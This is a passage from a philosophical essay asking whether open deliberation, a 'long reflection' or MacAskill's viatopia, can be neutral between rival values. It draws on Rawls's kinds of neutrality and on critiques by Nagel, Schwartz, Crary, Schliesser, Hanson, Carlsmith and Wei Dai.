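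The second step depends on what "reasonable" means. Rawls calls people reasonable if they are willing to live with others on fair terms and accept that sincere, intelligent people can disagree about the deepest questions. By that definition, someone who would suppress rival faiths is unreasonable, so almost no reasonable person rejects tolerance. But a defender who relies on this has put tolerance into the definition. If "reasonable" just means thoughtful, informed and sincere, the second step is clearly true. The third step is harder to assess because there are several ways of taking sides.

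### Neutrality of aim, procedure and effect

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. Institutions are neutral in aim if they are not designed to favour one religion or philosophy of life over another. They are neutral in effect if they do not influence which of these views gain or lose followers. Rawls claims only neutrality of aim for his own theory. It is not procedurally neutral, because its principles of justice are substantive moral claims, and he thinks neutrality of effect is impossible because any constitution makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others.

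Open deliberation cannot be neutral in its effects. Suppose a religious community has 10,000 members, and a tenth of each generation leaves after meeting outside ideas. If births only replace deaths, about 150 members will remain after forty generations, or roughly a thousand years, even if nobody wished the community harm. The community could keep its numbers steady by having about 11% more children, but then the surviving view would be one that encourages large families.

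In a post on Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser criticises MacAskill for ignoring the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. If diversity depends on institutions, somebody has to design them, and every design will help some cultures more than others.

Procedural neutrality is also impossible. Anyone who defends settling questions by argument has to claim that good arguments tend to win over time, that everyone deserves a hearing and that no existing authority has the last word. The first claim is factual, but the other two are moral. The New York Review of Books quotes a test from the legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman, which rules out any reason that requires a power holder to say that his own conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's. A defender of deliberation might try to pass this test by saying that nobody has yet shown their values to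 be correct. But a believer who thinks God has shown her values to be correct would take this as a denial of her faith.

Neutrality of aim is easier to achieve. The designers of a long reflection could avoid favouring utilitarians over Catholics, or socialists over libertarians, and not know which view would win. They would find it harder to be neutral between people who want to examine their values and people who don't. MacAskill's viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, would cultivate people's motivation to reflect, so it would deliberately promote one kind of character. He does not claim that viatopia would be neutral. In a note to his Forethought essay, he connects the liberal ideal of a neutral state with piecemeal problem-solving, which he considers insufficient for the transition to superintelligence.

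Rawls holds principles of justice fixed and asks the state to be neutral between ideas of the good life that respect those principles. In a long reflection, people would debate justice as well. They could not appeal to principles of justice to show that their procedure was fair unless they exempted those principles from debate, which would mean fixing a first-order value.

Leaving a question open can amount to taking a position on it. In a 1994 review titled *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel disputes the idea that government should be neutral between conceptions of the good life. He recalls the debates of 1858, in which Stephen Douglas wanted each American territory to decide for itself whether to allow slavery, without moral judgement from the national government. Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only if slavery was not a grave wrong. A convention that spends a century deciding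 whether apes are persons faces the same difficulty, because people will meanwhile either keep apes in cages or not.

### Goods that any society would want

MacAskill's list of societal primary goods seems to avoid the problem. If abundance, knowledge, security and peace help a society whatever its aims, people with very different values could all agree to secure them first. Rawls used primary goods for a similar purpose. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own religion, tastes or plans. He argued that they could still choose because they would all prefer more primary goods to fewer.

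Thomas Nagel, one of two critics who challenged this in 1973, argued that primary goods serve some plans much better than others. They are very useful to someone who wants to pursue her own path without interference, but less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members work together to develop their higher capacities. Nagel concluded that Rawls's thought experiment had an individualistic bias. His later essay *Rawls and Liberalism* traces the liberal tradition itself to the idea of "the moral sovereignty of each individual".

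Adina Schwartz, the other critic, argued in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973) that people who choose principles on the assumption that more wealth is better will tend to create a society whose members want more wealth. Someone who then discovered that she was a socialist might find such a society unacceptable, even with a generous share of its wealth.

Rawls answered that no individual has to accept more than she wants. A monk can turn down a pay rise, for example, but it is much harder for him to turn down his society's abundance, because it affects what his neighbours admire, what tempts his novices and what land around the monastery costs. A whole society either has MacAskill's goods or lacks them, so Schwartz's criticism applies to them even more strongly than to Rawls's.

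Some goals associated with open deliberation have wider appeal than others. Almost everyone with hopes for the future has a reason to want peace and a low risk of catastrophe, though exceptions include people who think human extinction would be good. Abundance and technology are more contentious. The Amish, for example, restrict technology because they think it can harm families and communities. Keeping many futures possible is more contentious still, since it mainly helps people who doubt their own values or hope to change other people's. Someone who is certain how everyone should live, and has the power to bring it about, gains nothing from keeping other futures possible.

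Allen Buchanan's *Revisability and Rational Choice* (1975) defends Rawls with an argument that resembles the case for viatopia. People may come to see that their present idea of a good life is mistaken, so they have reason to want flexible goods that would serve whatever idea replaces it. This is a good reason for anyone who accepts that she should be ready to revise her ideals, but it cannot persuade the objector, who rejects that readiness.

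In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls instead defines primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, whether or not every rational person would want them. He had already denied, in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), that a theory like his must be arbitrarily biased towards individualism, since it can draw on ideas of the good that citizens share. But the revised account openly depends on a moral ideal of citizenship. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Rawls's thought experiment requires primary goods to be neutral between people's preferences but cannot make them so. MacAskill could similarly redescribe his goods as what a society needs to steer itself by reflection. That would be accurate, but it would assume the ideal that the objector disputes.

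### People whom openness would burden

Parents who believe that God has revealed how to live, and that doubt can deprive a child of eternal life, will see an invitation to reflect much as other parents would see an invitation to let their children try heroin. A society can partly accommodate them by leaving their communities alone. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Rawls would also let such communities withdraw from much of modern life, but he would require their children to learn about their constitutional rights, so that they know that leaving their religion is not a crime. This requirement is small, but it is meant to ensure that children can leave, which is what these communities fear most.

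Schliesser's 2023 post on Crooked Timber starts from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's claim that people's basic interest is in not having to act against their conscience. A person can have this interest without caring about choosing their own ends. Schliesser observes that MacAskill wants a plurality of values to avoid early lock-in, but accepting deep moral disagreement would require more, including tolerance of "close-minded and morally risk-averse views". MacAskill values different societies largely because humanity can learn from them. Members of a religious community don't regard their faith as an experiment, even if it might be a useful one for everyone else.

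Schliesser also asks who gave MacAskill and his movement the authority to legislate for humanity, since neither living nor future people have consented. He expects people who find the movement's ends repugnant to resist them. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, examine similar worries about freedom, legitimacy and democracy, and argue that institutions designed for the long term conflict with these values less clearly than it first seems. A convention with delegates from every country would partly answer Schliesser's complaint, but people not yet born would still have no vote. That objection applies at least as strongly to a convention that fixes a moral code.

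Some people accept open debate in general but think that certain questions should stay closed. Suppose one delegate's grandparents were slaves. She is happy to argue about taxes or the treatment of apes. But if an official assembly met to consider whether people like her may be owned, she would feel wronged before anyone had spoken. She would object that treating the question as open denies her the standing that everyone else in the room takes for granted, even if the assembly reaches the right answer.

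A society could keep a question off the official agenda while letting private citizens discuss it, or forbid some of that discussion too. Germany's criminal code has explicitly punished Holocaust denial since 1994, whereas the American constitution protects it. Both countries value open debate, so agreeing to protect free speech doesn't settle which country's rule to adopt. The forum post *Questions about value lock-in, paternalism, and empowerment* connects this problem with the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society has to be intolerant of intolerance to survive. The post argues that nobody can protect other people's freedom to choose without being "opinionated in some meaningful way", because somebody has to decide which choices matter.

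Hanson objects to open deliberation on very different grounds. In *The Age of Em*, he describes a future in which emulations of human brains do nearly all the work and compete intensely. Many readers find this future horrifying. When a participant in a discussion of his views said that Hanson didn't want the future to go well by present human values, Hanson replied that he did have values and that such a world would probably contain more of what he valued than ours does. He preferred that world, even without constraints, to an endless long reflection, and he doubted that constraints people chose after reflecting would improve it.

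On Overcoming Bias, Hanson endorses MacAskill's call for more experiments with policies and institutions, but he would let competition do much of what MacAskill wants deliberation to do. From Hanson's point of view, a pause would favour people alive now, especially those who are good at debating, over the beings whose values would have spread without it. He is right about that, but competition favours values that help their holders work, fight or reproduce, so letting it run would not be neutral either.

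In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary argues that an uncritical attitude towards existing institutions is part of longtermism's "philosophical DNA". She thinks people can't understand an injustice by adding up welfare from a detached standpoint, because they need to know the history of the social arrangements that keep producing it. She also complains that Ord and MacAskill consider only responses to climate change that fit within the present economic system, and that rich foundations influence public life with little accountability to voters.

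Crary does not discuss the long reflection, but her criticism clearly bears on it. A society that pauses irreversible change starts its debate from the existing distribution of property and power. Everyone may be free to speak, but people whose ancestors lost their land still won't have it. Crary also thinks that movements against racism and environmental destruction have long been doing the work for the future that longtermists claim to have begun. If people learn about justice largely through such struggles, a calm debate among people who have never taken part in them might miss a great deal.

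A defender can answer that an open society leaves room for those movements, and for radical alternatives. A Happier World suggests that Marxists, environmentalists and anarchists could each try out their ideas in their own city. But a Marxist city would do nothing for workers elsewhere, and its founders might have to buy the land from its present owners. The society could instead redistribute property before the debate began. Crary might think this made the debate fairer, but libertarians would say it had settled one of the main questions in advance, so no starting point would look neutral to both.

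However, Crary goes too far in saying that the detached method disqualifies anyone who adopts it from recognising systematic injustice. Williams, for example, used quite abstract reasoning to argue that our society is probably responsible for a moral catastrophe and should make sacrifices on the scale of a war to find and end it.

### Why a procedure should outrank a conviction

Defenders of reflection usually assume that when someone's convictions conflict with the result of a good procedure, she should give up the convictions. Carlsmith doubts that any one way of idealising a person is uniquely right. He also asks why the procedure should take priority over the convictions. His example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. Some theories define her real values as those she would have if she were more like the person she wishes to be, so her wish to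 be kinder overrides her cruel desire. Carlsmith points out that both are desires, and that it is unclear why a desire about another desire should have more authority.

Most people are glad that Harriet's kinder wish wins, but perhaps only because they disapprove of cruelty. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that a better boy would turn him in. If Huck's view of who he ought to be had authority over his other feelings, it would override his sympathy for Jim. Readers who side with Harriet's wish but against Huck's view of who he ought to be are judging both by a first-order value.

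Rules that look purely formal raise the same difficulty. If a person's intuitions contradict one another, a procedure that demands consistency will make her discard some of them. Carlsmith asks why consistency should eliminate her other values instead of being one value to weigh against them, though he thinks there is more to say in its favour. Descriptions of an ideal thinker also tend to include traits such as empathy, vivid imagination and calm. Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" A member of a warrior culture might think empathy makes people worse judges of what honour requires, although MacAskill hoped everyone could accept empathy at the start of a long reflection.

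Treating procedures as the final standard also makes them hard to criticise. Some people would choose a way of thinking that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently ignorant. Most of us would call that a mistake, but we could not if each person's preferred procedure were the standard for judging everything else. Carlsmith thinks people can use their convictions to question a procedure, as well as the reverse.

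Carlsmith is writing about individuals, but conventions face a similar choice. Suppose a convention gives an assembly the final word on who is a person, and a century later the assembly excludes people with severe dementia. Citizens could conclude that they had been wrong about dementia or that the assembly had gone wrong, but because its word is final, they can act only on the first conclusion. A moral realist could justify this by arguing that the assembly is more likely than ordinary citizens to find the truth. She would then need evidence that the assembly is reliable, and part of that evidence would be its agreement with people's firmest convictions. An anti-realist who thinks the procedure creates the right answer cannot justify its authority this way.

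### Whether preserving options is just liberalism

Wei Dai argues for preserving options. His only premise is that careful philosophy has settled very little about what matters, so if the argument succeeds, people can accept it without being liberals.

A critic answered that, apart from efforts to prevent extinction, Dai's policy would be close to the main priorities of classical liberals. These liberals oppose conquerors such as the Nazis, which prevents global lock-in. They uphold democracy, which prevents political lock-in at home, and free speech, which prevents ideological lock-in. They also support economic growth, which gives their descendants more options. The critic thought the two overlap because some rules of thumb are so reliable that people can arrive at them in many ways, including through careful philosophy.

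The critic also thought it was one of the riskier ones, because more philosophy might bring lock-in closer. Historically, intellectuals have been especially eager to commit society to a detailed system of values. Most people took communism or their official religion less seriously, even when they nominally supported it.

Dai accepted that the policies overlapped on matters such as free speech but thought calling this convergence was a stretch. One of his main aims, which is not a standard liberal goal, is for people to base their moral views on careful reasoning instead of competition for status. He also wanted an explicit principle that people could use to decide when to adjust a rule of thumb. His example of a revolution that came from flawed ideas was Sun Yat-sen's attempt to turn China from a monarchy into a democratic republic overnight, without the education or culture to support it.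 Dai argued that introducing a liberal institution at the wrong time contributed to a later communist takeover and so reduced people's options.

The two policies also differ in other ways. De Marneffe (2024) quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz's comparison of liberal justice with traffic management, which lets travellers avoid collisions without agreeing on "how to rank destinations". A long reflection places much greater demands on the travellers, who are expected to reconsider where they are going and to delay some journeys until everyone has thought about it. A liberal of Schmidtz's kind could support free speech for its own sake and still object when the government stopped her from launching a starship or binding her estate to her religion.

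So the critic is right about many of the policies, but the aim behind them is more demanding than ordinary liberalism, and some liberals will oppose it. Dai admitted that his own community, where people gain status by finding flaws in arguments, must look as absurd to outsiders as any other niche status game. Outsiders may reasonably suspect that a world organised around careful argument would suit members of such a community best.

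### How defenders can respond

Defenders could concede that favouring open deliberation is not neutral and say that openness is a substantive value worth fighting for. They would then have to convince people that being able to correct moral mistakes matters more than the certainty, unity or obedience that some would lose. They could cite many past moral errors in support. But they would also have to hold their own rules for debate to the standard they apply to others. On the numbers used earlier, a rule was worth making permanent only if it was about 98.9% likely to be right, and few people could be that sure of any detailed set of them. The concession therefore fits best with a short list of rules that are hard but not impossible to change.

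Another response is that openness is useful to most people whatever they value. MacAskill argues that if everyone could be sure that no group would lock in its values, no group would feel pressure to do so first, and all would avoid a dangerous race. Suppose ten equally powerful groups each had a one in ten chance of locking in their values, and the winner would get everything it wanted while the others got nothing. If each group could expect to get half of what it wanted in an open society, all ten should prefer openness, including those that despise it as an ideal.

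But their support would depend on the balance of power. If one group grew until it had a 60% chance of winning, it would do better to fix its values. Rawls describes sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants as tolerating each other on these terms. Each side believed that rulers should uphold the true religion, so each would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. He calls this a *modus vivendi* and contrasts it with a consensus in which people support tolerance for their own moral reasons. A truce could still be valuable if it gave people time to acquire those reasons, but a long reflection would need to survive many shifts in power.

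A society that lets people revise a contested procedure, to avoid entrenching it, still needs a rule for making revisions, and people could contest that rule too. For example, if they came to think that debate gave too much weight to clever speakers, they could debate that and change the rules, but someone could question the rule they used to make the change. If they put one rule beyond amendment, as some constitutions do, they would entrench that rule. If they let the highest rule govern its own amendment, a majority might use it to end debate permanently. If they kept adding higher rules, they would never reach a decision.

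Carlsmith's idea of judging in both directions avoids this regress because it treats no level as final. Citizens would test the procedure and their convictions against each other, which is probably how people reform their institutions. This approach is not neutral, since it favours those whose convictions are already common. It also gives openness no special protection. If enough people found the results of debate intolerable, they could abandon it for the same kind of reason that others had for adopting it.

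The most modest response is that openness shuts out fewer views than the alternatives. Suppose there are ten communities. Three want the whole world to live by their rules, and the other seven want only to live by their own. Two of those seven also want to keep their children from hearing rival views or leaving. If one of the three fixes its code for everyone, only that community gets what it wants. In an open society where anyone may leave, five communities get what they want. The three that want to set rules for the whole world have a weak complaint, since no arrangement could satisfy more than one of them.

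But the world could also be divided permanently into ten territories, with each community free to close its borders. Seven of the ten communities would then get what they wanted. By this count, partition is better than open deliberation, even though it would lock in ten sets of values.

A defender will object that the count ignores children who grow up in the two closed communities and come to disagree with them. If she says that these children have a right to choose their own ends, she again relies on a value that the communities reject. She can argue better from Kukathas's claim. The closed communities ask outsiders not to make them act against their conscience, but dissenters who cannot leave have to act against their own conscience every day. The communities are therefore refusing dissenters what they ask for themselves. They could reply that a mistaken conscience deserves no protection,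 but then any rival that thinks the communities are mistaken could deny them protection on the same grounds.
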